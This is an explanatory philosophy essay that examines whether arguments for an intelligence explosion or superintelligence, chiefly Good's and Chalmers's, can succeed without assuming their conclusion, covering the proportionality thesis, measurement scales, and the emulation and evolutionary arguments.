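# Can a Technological Singularity or Godlike AI Be Argued For Without Assuming It?

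## What is claimed, and what a logical argument can show

The technological singularity is a break in history that some writers expect once machines become far more intelligent than people. In the usual account, engineers first build an AI system about as capable as a human. Such systems then help build better ones, which help build still better ones. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, speeds up until it produces superintelligence, which is AI far more intelligent than any human. Some people think anyone who reasons carefully will come to expect this, while others think the expectation is closer to faith. The question is whether an argument could lead someone to expect superintelligence without assuming it from the start.

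### The terms

Human-level AI is AI at least as capable as an average human across intellectual tasks. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) calls this "AI", and uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. Superintelligence, his "AI++", is AI far beyond the most capable human in nearly every intellectual task. He suggests that "far beyond" means as far as the most intelligent human is beyond a mouse. No existing scale measures such a distance, and Chalmers admits that his definitions make sense only if intelligence is a real property that we can compare between systems. He stipulates that intelligence is judged by behaviour alone, which sets aside whether a machine would be conscious, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way.

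The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguishes thinking faster from thinking better. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he asks readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. A human-equivalent mind running a million times faster would be formidable, but he calls it only "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would have to think better as well as faster.

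An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement that accelerates until it produces superintelligence. Some writers define it more strictly. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) require that the change come fairly rapidly and produce systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". This is much more demanding than surpassing any one person, since a machine could be a better physicist than any living physicist and still fall short of what all of them achieve together.

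"AI god" is an informal name for a superintelligence so powerful that no person or institution could resist or correct it. The definition of superintelligence covers performance on intellectual tasks, not control of resources such as electricity, so anyone who predicts an AI god also needs to argue that superintelligence would lead to that much power.

### Where the idea comes from

As early as 1951, Alan Turing expected machines to overtake us. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes his view that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The word "singularity" comes from a different source, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) memorial to his friend, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity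 in the history of the race". The remark is one sentence long and does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam doesn't make clear which of them chose the word, though later writers have attributed it to von Neumann.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. If such a machine were built, he wrote, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But in a line Vinge quotes, he called it only "more probable than not" that one would be built within the twentieth century.

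Vinge connected the word "singularity" to the mechanism. At a 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA, he described a point at which "our old models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea in *The Singularity Is Near*. In its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), he defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Good had expected machines to leave people behind, but Kurzweil expects people to merge with them. He bases his case more on exponential trends across many technologies than on any one invention.

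### Three meanings of "singularity"

These authors differ in what they predict, and Chalmers distinguishes three senses of "singularity". In the loose sense, it is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, roughly what Ulam reported. In the core sense, it is Good's recursive mechanism, in which machines build better machines. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity.

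The strict sense comes from a short piece of arithmetic. Suppose a machine needs two years of its own thinking time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and suppose every successor can do the same. The first step takes two calendar years. The second takes one, because the designer now thinks twice as fast, and the third takes six months. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

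After *n* steps, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed, speed has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ and intelligence by a factor of 1.1ⁿ. After twenty steps, the machines think about a million times faster than the first one did and are 6.7 times as intelligent, on whatever scale gives that number meaning. About two minutes of the four years remain, and infinitely many more generations fit into that time.

No physical process can become infinite. Chalmers points out that relativity and quantum mechanics, or even just a finite supply of energy, would stop the series. But he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, so a series that stopped early could still produce machines far more intelligent than us. Physical limits therefore rule out a singularity in the strict sense, but they don't refute Good's mechanism. Kurzweil's argument doesn't need infinity either, because an exponential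 curve has a finite value on every date. He writes that growth rates "will still be finite", though so steep that they look vertical.

"Singular growth" means growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in a mathematical model. "Technological singularity" means a break in history caused by an intelligence explosion, though Chalmers uses "singularity" for the explosion alone. The distinction matters because a faster pace of invention is evidence for a singularity in the loose sense but may have no bearing on whether machines can redesign themselves.

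### What an argument can do

A deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives roughly this example: every toaster is made of gold, and anything made of gold is a time machine, so every toaster is a time machine. The argument is valid, since anyone who accepted both premises would have to accept the conclusion, but it is unsound because both premises are false.

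It is just as easy to produce a valid argument for superintelligence:

1. If the sun rises tomorrow, there will one day be superintelligence.
2. The sun will rise tomorrow.
3. Therefore, there will one day be superintelligence.

The second premise is about as safe as any statement about the future can be. All of the doubt is therefore about the first premise, which the argument does nothing to support. Replacing "never" with "one day" would produce an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion.

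David Hume gave a general reason why logic alone can't settle such questions. *The Problem of Induction*, by Henderson, explains his reasoning that a demonstrative argument, which doesn't rely on observation, can establish only what we cannot deny without contradiction. We can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change, or that 2100 will arrive without superintelligence. A valid argument can still reach a conclusion about 2100, but it needs a premise that already covers 2100, such as a law of nature or a trend that the arguer assumes will continue. Hume also held that every inference from past to future assumes that the future will resemble the past. This problem applies to everyday predictions as much as to predictions about AI, so it gives no special reason to doubt the singularity. Henderson also notes that Hume's point about contradiction does not rule out an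 argument that a conclusion is *probable*.

The point of writing the argument out is to find the assumption in it. Chalmers favours formalising speculative claims because this shows exactly what an opponent has to deny, and we can then ask what else the opponent would have to accept. Often the important premise is unstated. *Validity and Soundness*, a textbook chapter from Open Education Alberta, recommends supplying whatever premise an argument needs to become valid. For example, to make "computers have been getting faster for decades, so they will soon outthink us" valid, we have to add that the trend will continue and that speed is enough for intelligence. Vinge's example of a dog's mind run at high speed, which might still never reach human insight, is a reason to doubt the second premise.

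An argument assumes its own conclusion if one of its premises has no support unless one already believes the conclusion. Validity alone is not this fault, since the premises of any valid argument together guarantee its conclusion. An argument can persuade a doubter if she has reasons to accept each premise that don't depend on already believing in superintelligence. Finding a bad premise defeats only that argument, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

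Some premises can be accepted independently of the conclusion because they are true by definition. If an ultraintelligent machine is one that beats us at every intellectual activity, and designing machines is an intellectual activity, then it beats us at designing machines. This is certain, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can build such a machine, or whether it would be slightly or vastly better at design. Physical laws are also reliable premises, but they are more useful for ruling out outcomes, such as infinite intelligence, than for showing that a permitted outcome will occur.

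Most of the positive case rests on observed regularities. Vinge based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Kurzweil holds that the rate of technological progress doubles every decade. He illustrates the power of doubling with a lake on which lily pads cover less than 1% of the surface. The owner sees no danger and goes on holiday, and seven doublings later the pads have covered the whole lake. The example is a good warning against judging exponential growth by its early stages, but the growth in it also stops when the lake is full. We can't tell from past growth alone how far technological progress can go.

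Because a mathematical model lets us derive precisely what follows from a set of assumptions, it is easy to mistake for evidence that the assumptions hold. The four-year series above is such a model, and it no longer reaches infinity at the end of year four if each generation needs even one extra day to manufacture the new hardware, because infinitely many generations would then take infinitely many days.

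The remaining support is expert testimony. We rely on such testimony constantly, and it is worth more when the expert has a good track record. The record on dates isn't encouraging here. Chalmers lists Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and a 1996 forecast by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, of a singularity by 2021. Yudkowsky later gave up both the date and the argument from hardware trends behind it. Von Neumann's record as a forecaster was mixed too. Ulam found his political forecasts before the Second World War amazingly accurate, but right after the war von Neumann thought a new calamity extremely likely, and it did not come. Ulam guessed that von Neumann had looked at history too rationally. A missed date is evidence against a forecaster's timing, but not against the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent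 machine.

### Five claims that sound alike

People who say that superintelligence "is coming" may mean any of the following:

1. It is possible: nothing in logic or physics rules it out.
2. It is likely: the chance that it comes by some date is high.
3. It is inevitable unless something prevents it.
4. It is inevitable whatever anyone does.
5. It is avoidable: people could act in a way that would stop it.

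The weakest claim is that a singularity or godlike AI is possible, which doesn't make it likely. Many things that physics allows will never happen because no one can do them or no one wants to.

Chalmers defends conditional inevitability, the claim that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. This definition covers only obstacles to using a capacity that the systems have. If it covered anything that prevents a singularity, the claim would be a tautology. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that a shortage of resources might count as a defeater, or might show that the capacity was never there. The more obstacles a defender counts as defeaters, the harder the claim is to refute and the less it predicts.

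Conditional inevitability also doesn't settle how likely superintelligence is. Suppose that superintelligence is certain if no defeater intervenes, and that any defeater would stop it for good. Then its probability is one minus the probability of a defeater, so someone who accepts the conditional claim but thinks a defeater is 70% likely should think superintelligence is 30% likely.

For the same reason, superintelligence can be both avoidable and inevitable unless prevented. An infection may be certain to kill a patient if untreated, even though antibiotics would certainly save her. Her death is avoidable, and the fact that she will die without treatment is a reason to treat her. Avoidability does contradict the claim that superintelligence will come whatever anyone does.

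That claim is a form of fatalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* defines as the view that the future is inevitable and we are powerless to shape it. The ancient case for it, the Lazy Argument, also concerned a patient. It has always been true either that you will recover or that you won't, so there is no point in calling a doctor. The Stoics believed that everything is fated, but they rejected this argument because you may be fated to recover *by* calling the doctor. "It will happen" does not entail "it will happen whatever we do", so even a perfectly accurate prediction of superintelligence would not show that nobody could have stopped it.

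Writers on the singularity move easily between these claims. Vinge allows that the singularity may never happen, then argues that if it can happen it will, because competition would defeat any ban. He later adds that we still have the freedom to set the initial conditions. It is consistent to treat the event as unavoidable and its character as open, but these are different claims. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation devoted to the subject, took the same position when it wrote that it did not know exactly when the intelligence explosion would occur but wanted to make the consequences good. It added that if the outcome were predetermined, there would be no point in trying to intervene.

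## The argument set out as premises and conclusion

Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once people had a machine good enough to design a better one, an explosion "will clearly occur". His later paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, replaces "clearly" with "unquestionably". The later argument starts from an ultraintelligent machine, defined as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, and concludes that human intelligence would be left far behind.

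Part of this conclusion follows from the definition, because a machine that far surpasses every human has left human intelligence behind before it designs anything. Good still has to show that the machine would start a series of better and better machines, and that the series would accelerate.

Chalmers spells out how the series would start. If the machine is a better designer than people are, it can design something more intelligent than any machine that people can design. People designed the machine itself, so it follows that it can design something more intelligent than itself. But the same reasoning leads to a third machine only if the second is a better designer than the first, and Good defines the machine only by comparison with people.

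Even if every machine is a better designer than the one before, an explosion need not follow. The gains could shrink, as in the series 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, which rises forever but never reaches 2. Or the gains could hold steady while each new machine takes ten times as long to design as the last. So the claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow rests on unstated assumptions about whether each machine can design a better one, how fast the gains shrink, and how long each round takes.

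Chalmers reports a parody that shows the gap. A teacher in the audience at a Berkeley discussion pointed out that teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so if we trained a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher, she could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Hardly anyone expects one, and Chalmers suggests some reasons: we may not know how to train a superteacher, a teacher who is 10% better may not have pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the brain may limit what any training can do. He adds that a defender can say AI design differs from teaching in these respects. That may be true, but it needs its own evidence, because Good's wording fits both cases equally well.

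### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument as three premises and a conclusion. In the terms used here, with "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, it runs:

1. Absent defeaters, human-level AI will arrive before long.
2. Absent defeaters, if human-level AI arrives, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, if AI+ arrives, superintelligence will follow soon after.
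4. Therefore, absent defeaters, superintelligence will arrive before too long.

He calls the premises the equivalence, extension and amplification premises. The argument is valid, since the second and third simply chain together.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon afters", which he treats as roughly "within centuries", allowing an extra century or so. He thinks "within years" would be a reasonable reading of "soon after", but he prefers the more cautious "within decades".

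Without these loose time limits, the argument would be open to an objection from the economist Robin Hanson. He said the conclusion was too weak to be significant, because IQ scores already rise by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing, so intelligence would eventually get that far anyway. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to 90 points in 300 years, which would at best bring people to the level of AI+.

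"Absent defeaters" appears in every line of the argument. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as a war or a shortage of resources, and motivational ones, where people or machines stop others from building a successor or don't want to build one themselves. An AI+ might decline to create a successor because its designers made it that way, or because it concludes that a successor would not be in its interests.

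Chalmers supports the equivalence premise by arguing that we could emulate a human brain, or do deliberately what evolution did blindly. The extension premise relies on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces human-level AI, AI+ follows almost by definition, so the substantive claim is that the method will be extendible.

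Some methods of creating human-level intelligence can't be improved to create greater intelligence. Human reproduction is the standard method, but as Chalmers points out, better sex would not give us more intelligent babies. Making a brain emulation more accurate also stops helping once the copy is accurate. Programming and machine learning look more promising, because engineers can usually improve an existing program or learning algorithm. They would only have to improve it enough to get from an average human to slightly beyond the best one. An opponent who denies that this is possible would have to hold that human intelligence happens to lie at a limit, either of intelligence itself or of our ability to create it.

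### The proof by induction

The amplification premise takes the place of Good's "unquestionably". Chalmers derives it by mathematical induction, which works like a row of dominoes. If the first domino falls, and each falling domino knocks over the next, they all fall.

Call the first AI+ "AI₁" and its creator "AI₀". Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them, and say that one system is significantly more intelligent than another if the gap is at least δ. An AIₙ₊₁ is a system that an AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than its creator. The argument is then:

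1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. For every *n* above zero, if there is an AIₙ, then absent defeaters there will be an AIₙ₊₁.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every *n*, there will be superintelligence.
4. Therefore, if there is AI+, then absent defeaters there will be superintelligence.

Line 2 is the step from an AIₙ to an AIₙ₊₁. Suppose that an AIₙ exists. It is significantly more intelligent than its creator, and Chalmers claims that any such system can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could create. Since its creator created the AIₙ, the AIₙ can create a system at least δ more intelligent than itself. Absent defeaters, it will do so, and the new system is an AIₙ₊₁.

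Some of the steps are true by definition and others are claims about the world:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| If there is AI+, there is an AI₁ | Definition: AI₁ is just a name for the first AI+ |
| Each AIₙ is at least δ more intelligent than its creator | Definition of AIₙ |
| Absent defeaters, a system that can create a more intelligent one will do so | Definition: a defeater is whatever stops a system from using this capacity |
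| A significantly more intelligent system can create something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could | Substantive |
| Enough steps of size δ add up to superintelligence | Substantive, and dependent on the scale |
| The steps come soon after one another | Substantive: Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than our brains |

The definitions make the argument valid, but they give us no reason to expect superintelligence. All of that comes from the substantive steps.

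The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, which set a minimum increase of δ for every generation. This answers the objection as a point of logic, since steps of at least δ eventually pass any finite target. But the definitions don't guarantee that machines will keep improving by that much. If the gains eventually fall below δ, no machine will qualify as the next AIₙ₊₁, and line 2 will be false. Chalmers accepts that a critic can still challenge line 2 on these grounds.

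### The proportionality thesis

Line 2 depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the premise that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design should be at least 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design.

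The thesis isn't enough to produce an explosion. If every system could design machines 90% as intelligent as itself, and no better, then doubling a designer's intelligence would double the intelligence of what it could design. The thesis would hold, but each generation would be less intelligent than the last. An explosion also needs a first designer that can design something more intelligent than itself. The equivalence and extension premises are meant to establish that humans are such a designer.

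If we can outdo ourselves and the thesis holds, intelligence grows like money at compound interest. With a gain of 10% per generation, it is 1.1ⁿ times its starting value after *n* generations, so it takes 49 generations to pass a hundredfold increase. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and keep halving. Intelligence is then multiplied by 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, which never gets past about 1.21.

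Shrinking gains don't always lead to a ceiling, however. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that if a system gains 1 unit in the first round, ½ in the second, ⅓ in the third and so on, the total still grows without limit. Percentage gains that shrink in the same way, starting from 10%, give the last row here:

| Gains per generation | After 10 generations | After 49 generations | In the long run |
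|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.6 times the start | 107 times | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | Never passes about 1.21 times |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.33 times | 1.55 times | No limit |

In the last case, a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. At one generation per second, that is more than a hundred times the present age of the universe. Gains that shrink fairly slowly would therefore prevent superintelligence on any timescale we care about, so a critic doesn't need to find a ceiling on intelligence.

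Chalmers describes three ways the thesis could fail: intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Against an upper limit, he argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to bring us close to one. The search for better designs could still get stuck at a point where every small change makes things worse, but he thinks the enormous number of possible designs makes this less likely, and an intelligent designer could also spot a promising but very different design and move straight to it. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but replies that a 10% gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10%. His evidence for this is the example of Alan Turing, which is the weakest part of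 the case.

His argument would also work if the thesis held only for one type of system, one size of step, and a limited number of generations, such as 100. This narrower claim is much easier to believe than one about every possible mind, and at 10% improvement per generation, 49 generations would be enough for a hundredfold increase. But a defeater could end even a short series at any step. If each generation had an independent 2% chance of being stopped by one, the chance of getting through 49 generations would be about 37%.

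If the thesis fails early, Chalmers falls back on speed and numbers. He asks us to imagine a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He says such a being might not be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, but it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. This would require enormous amounts of hardware but no further gain in the quality of thought. Faster thinking would not by itself speed up any part of the work that has to wait for a physical experiment.

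Chalmers says that he has no conclusive argument that superintelligence is possible, and that the success of his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 published commentaries on his article focused on that thesis.

### Doing without "intelligence"

Some people doubt that intelligence is a single property that we could measure in both humans and machines. Chalmers therefore gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It uses two capacities, *G*, which has to be self-amplifying, and *H*, which is something we care about. For example, *G* might be programming ability and *H* some kind of reasoning.

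For any system *x*, let *G*′(*x*) be the highest level of *G* that *x* can give to a system it creates. *G* is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold. First, we can create something with more *G* than we have, so *G*′(us) > *G*(us). Second, among our creations and their successors, whenever one system has more *G* than another, its *G*′ is higher by at least the same ratio. The second condition is the proportionality thesis, stated for *G* instead of intelligence.

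Let AI₀ be us, and let AI₁ be a system we create with more *G* than ourselves. Let δ now be the ratio *G*(AI₁)/*G*(AI₀) rather than a difference. By the second condition, *G*′(AI₁) is at least δ times *G*′(AI₀). But *G*′(AI₀) is at least *G*(AI₁), because we created AI₁. So AI₁ can create an AI₂ with at least δ times its own *G*. The same reasoning applies to AI₂ and its successors, so after *n* generations *G* is at least δⁿ times our level. Since δ is greater than 1, *G* passes every finite level, absent defeaters.

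For *H* to explode too, it only has to track *G* loosely, meaning that a large enough increase in *G* always brings *H* up to any level we choose. If a hundredfold increase in *H* required a thousandfold increase in *G*, and *G* grew by 10% per generation, that would take 73 generations. But loose tracking puts no limit on how large the increase in *G* must be, so *H* might barely rise in practice even if it could in principle reach any level.

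On this version, an explosion in one ability doesn't automatically bring the others with it. Chalmers thinks the ability to do science is more likely than the ability to be happy to rise with a self-amplifying capacity. Abilities that go together in humans may also be separate in machines. For example, skill at calculation might rise without wisdom. He adds that *G* could help indirectly, since a better designer need not be any happier but might be better at creating happy systems. He expects enough abilities to be linked in one of these ways for an explosion to be interesting, though he calls it an open question how far they are linked. Someone could therefore accept an explosion in programming ability and deny that it would produce superintelligence.

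### The problem of scale

Even without the word "intelligence", the proof needs something measurable, because it compares ratios of *G*. A statement like "this system has 10% more *G* than that one" must therefore have a definite meaning. The meaning is clear enough for height or memory, but much less so for intelligence. Few people would say that a person with an IQ of 140 is twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70.

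Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, there will almost certainly be another measure, perhaps the logarithm of the first, on which it fails. (The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to get it, so the logarithms of 10, 100 and 1,000 are 1, 2 and 3.) Suppose a machine scores 10 on some measure and each generation scores 10% more than the last. After 49 generations the score is about 1,067. On the logarithmic scale, the same machines go from 1 to about 3.03, and the gain per generation falls from 4.1% to 1.4%, so steady proportionate gains on the first measure become diminishing returns on the second.

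The argument's premises depend on which scale we use to measure intelligence, but whether a machine is superintelligent can't, because the scale doesn't change what the machine can do. Chalmers therefore allows only measures that fit our intuitive judgments well enough and on which the final multiple would amount to superintelligence. This rules out proving the conclusion by picking an odd scale, such as one on which pocket calculators are already undergoing an intelligence explosion. It still leaves a lot open, because we may intuitively rank Einstein above an average person and a person above a mouse without having any sense of the ratio in either case.

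The same issue affects the evidence. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power applied grew exponentially, but performance improved only linearly. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. He also notes that the number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and doubts that computers became that much more intelligent. He invites advocates of the singularity to produce a measure on which performance grows exponentially, if they have one.

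Ord doesn't mention Thorstad, but he objects to this kind of reading of the chess results. Researchers usually measure chess strength in Elo points. Elo is a logarithmic scale, based on a model in which the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. On the usual scale, a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, and an 800-point lead means about a hundred to one. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. Ord says it is unclear whether "linear" or "exponential" describes this progress better.

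I think Ord's point takes away most of the force of the chess and Go results as evidence for diminishing returns.

 

This point about Elo doesn't make the chess and Go results evidence for an explosion, since winning at ever longer odds against a fixed opponent is not obviously the same as becoming proportionally more intelligent. It also doesn't settle how to interpret the results on protein folding, weather or oil, because each of their scales would need to be examined separately. There is also a gap between all five results and the proportionality thesis, because the results relate computing power to performance, while the thesis relates a designer's intelligence to the intelligence of what it designs. A better designer might get more out of the same computing power.

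If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, and if it reaches infinity at a finite date, its logarithm does too. Ord uses this to argue that a test for growth to infinity doesn't depend on whether we choose a measure or its logarithm. A defender of Chalmers could likewise claim only that the series passes every level of ability, without saying that the gains are proportionate. This would avoid the problem of scale but would mean giving up the estimate of 49 generations. The series in the last row of the table above also has no limit, yet it would take longer than the age of the universe to make much progress.

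### The Turing example

As evidence that returns won't diminish, Chalmers compares Turing with an average human. He says the difference in their design ability was relatively small, but it led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from one moment in history. Critics of the singularity can agree that returns were high at that moment and still deny that they would stay high through a long process of self-improvement. The moment was also favourable, because Turing worked at the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas or run into shortages of resources.

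Thorstad also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability in this example. According to the proportionality thesis, more intelligent systems are better designers, but Chalmers compares people who differ in design ability. Thorstad suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but much worse at designing intelligent machines. If so, the example is evidence against a close link between intelligence and design ability.

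A defender can answer the second objection by switching to the *G* and *H* version and letting *G* be design ability, which removes intelligence from the argument. Thorstad anticipates this reply and finds the example no better. For *G* to be self-amplifying, Turing's machines would have needed design ability of their own, and it isn't obvious that they had any. Nor is it obvious that Turing's advantage over an average person was small. If we judge designers by what they design, the computer is a reason to think his advantage was enormous. In that case, a large gain in the designer produced a large gain in the design, which is much less surprising.

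Defenders now have better examples than Turing's machines. Ord lists cases in which AI systems have found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in running neural networks, and have helped to write the code for new AI systems. These systems clearly have some design ability, so they answer one of Thorstad's objections. But the examples don't show that a better system improves its successor by a proportionate amount, and people still did much of the work.

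The first objection is harder to answer. Chalmers can weaken it by claiming only that the thesis holds for a limited number of generations, but one comparison is weak evidence even for that. Ord goes further and argues that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about returns outside that range, because returns could later rise or fall. He still counts high returns as some evidence for an explosion and low returns as some evidence against it, and he recommends looking at how the returns themselves are changing. A record of several successive generations of AI systems, each helping to design the next, would therefore be much better evidence about the proportionality thesis than a comparison between Turing and his neighbours.

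## Whether machines can match and surpass human intelligence

The proportionality thesis matters only if machines become intelligent enough to start the series. Under Chalmers's equivalence premise, machines reach human-level intelligence, and under his extension premise, they surpass it. He supports the equivalence premise with an argument from the brain and another from evolution.

### The emulation argument

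1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and every organ other than the brain appears to fit this definition. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, so an emulated brain would respond to a crossword clue roughly as the original would. Premise 3 is close to true by definition because Chalmers judges intelligence by behaviour alone.

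Anyone who rejects premise 1 has to say which part of the brain's workings is not mechanical. The usual candidate is a nonphysical mind that affects the brain in ways no artificial process could copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence for this stronger claim, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

The timing depends on premise 2. Chalmers argues that we can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, so we could emulate any machine by simulating enough of them. This shows at most that emulation is possible in principle, and leaves open how much computing power it would take and how anyone would record a brain in enough detail. He bases "before long" on the general progress of science, though he had the impression that most neuroscientists found the existing forecasts too optimistic. The argument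 is therefore a good reason to think human-level AI is possible, but a weaker reason to expect it within centuries.

### The evolutionary argument

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. Chalmers infers that people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. An opponent could reply that evolution had supernatural help, or make the more serious objection that it had an enormous amount of luck.

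Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument. In one, engineers rerun evolution on computers. To estimate the computing power needed, Shulman and Bostrom count neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each gives 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to include other animals. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons for a billion years within one year, at 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, would take 10³⁷ operations per second. With cruder or finer models of a neuron, the estimate ranges from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶, and another century of progress at the usual pace would barely have reached 10³¹. Engineers could skip much of evolution's waste, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation by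 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

The other version of the evolutionary argument takes evolution's success only as evidence that producing intelligence is not extremely hard, and concludes that clever engineers will probably manage it without rerunning evolution. Shulman and Bostrom warn that this can become circular. The conclusion requires some optimism about engineers, which evolution gives us no evidence for, and someone with enough of that optimism would not need the evolutionary argument.

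### What if evolution was lucky?

Both versions assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. But even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever produced it, any intelligent observers would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet, because the planets where it failed have no such observers. Because of this observation selection effect, we may be unable to infer anything from our own existence about how hard intelligence was to evolve.

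Whether it does depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You know this setup and discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, here all the people God created. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number, and the odds become even once you see it.

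The objection disappears if we apply the Self-Indication Assumption to evolution. Someone who began with no preference between easy and hard evolution would end up thinking easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, because it produces that many more observers like us. But under the same assumption, anyone who gives any chance at all to a world with infinitely many people like us must conclude with certainty that we live in one. Many people would take that as a reason to distrust the assumption.

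On the Self-Sampling Assumption, we need evidence that the selection effect does not guarantee. One kind is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows and elephants also became intelligent separately from us, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Observers could have existed without any of these animals, so evolving a clever animal from a simple nervous system probably didn't take extraordinary luck. The evidence doesn't cover the nervous system itself, which evolved only once, or the step from crow-level to human-level intelligence.

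The other kind of evidence is timing. A step is "hard" if evolution would be expected to need longer than the planet's habitable life to take it. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in a time *t* is roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to evolve on Earth, which may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. So among planets where intelligence evolves, the share that finish as early as ours is about (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. That share is about a fifth for seven hard steps and less than one in a billion for a hundred. A long chain of hard steps is therefore unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom add that at most one hard step probably fell within the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

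A few hard steps in evolution could still make intelligence extremely rare. The physicist Brandon Carter took our late arrival as a sign that they did, since we would probably have appeared earlier if intelligence evolved quickly.

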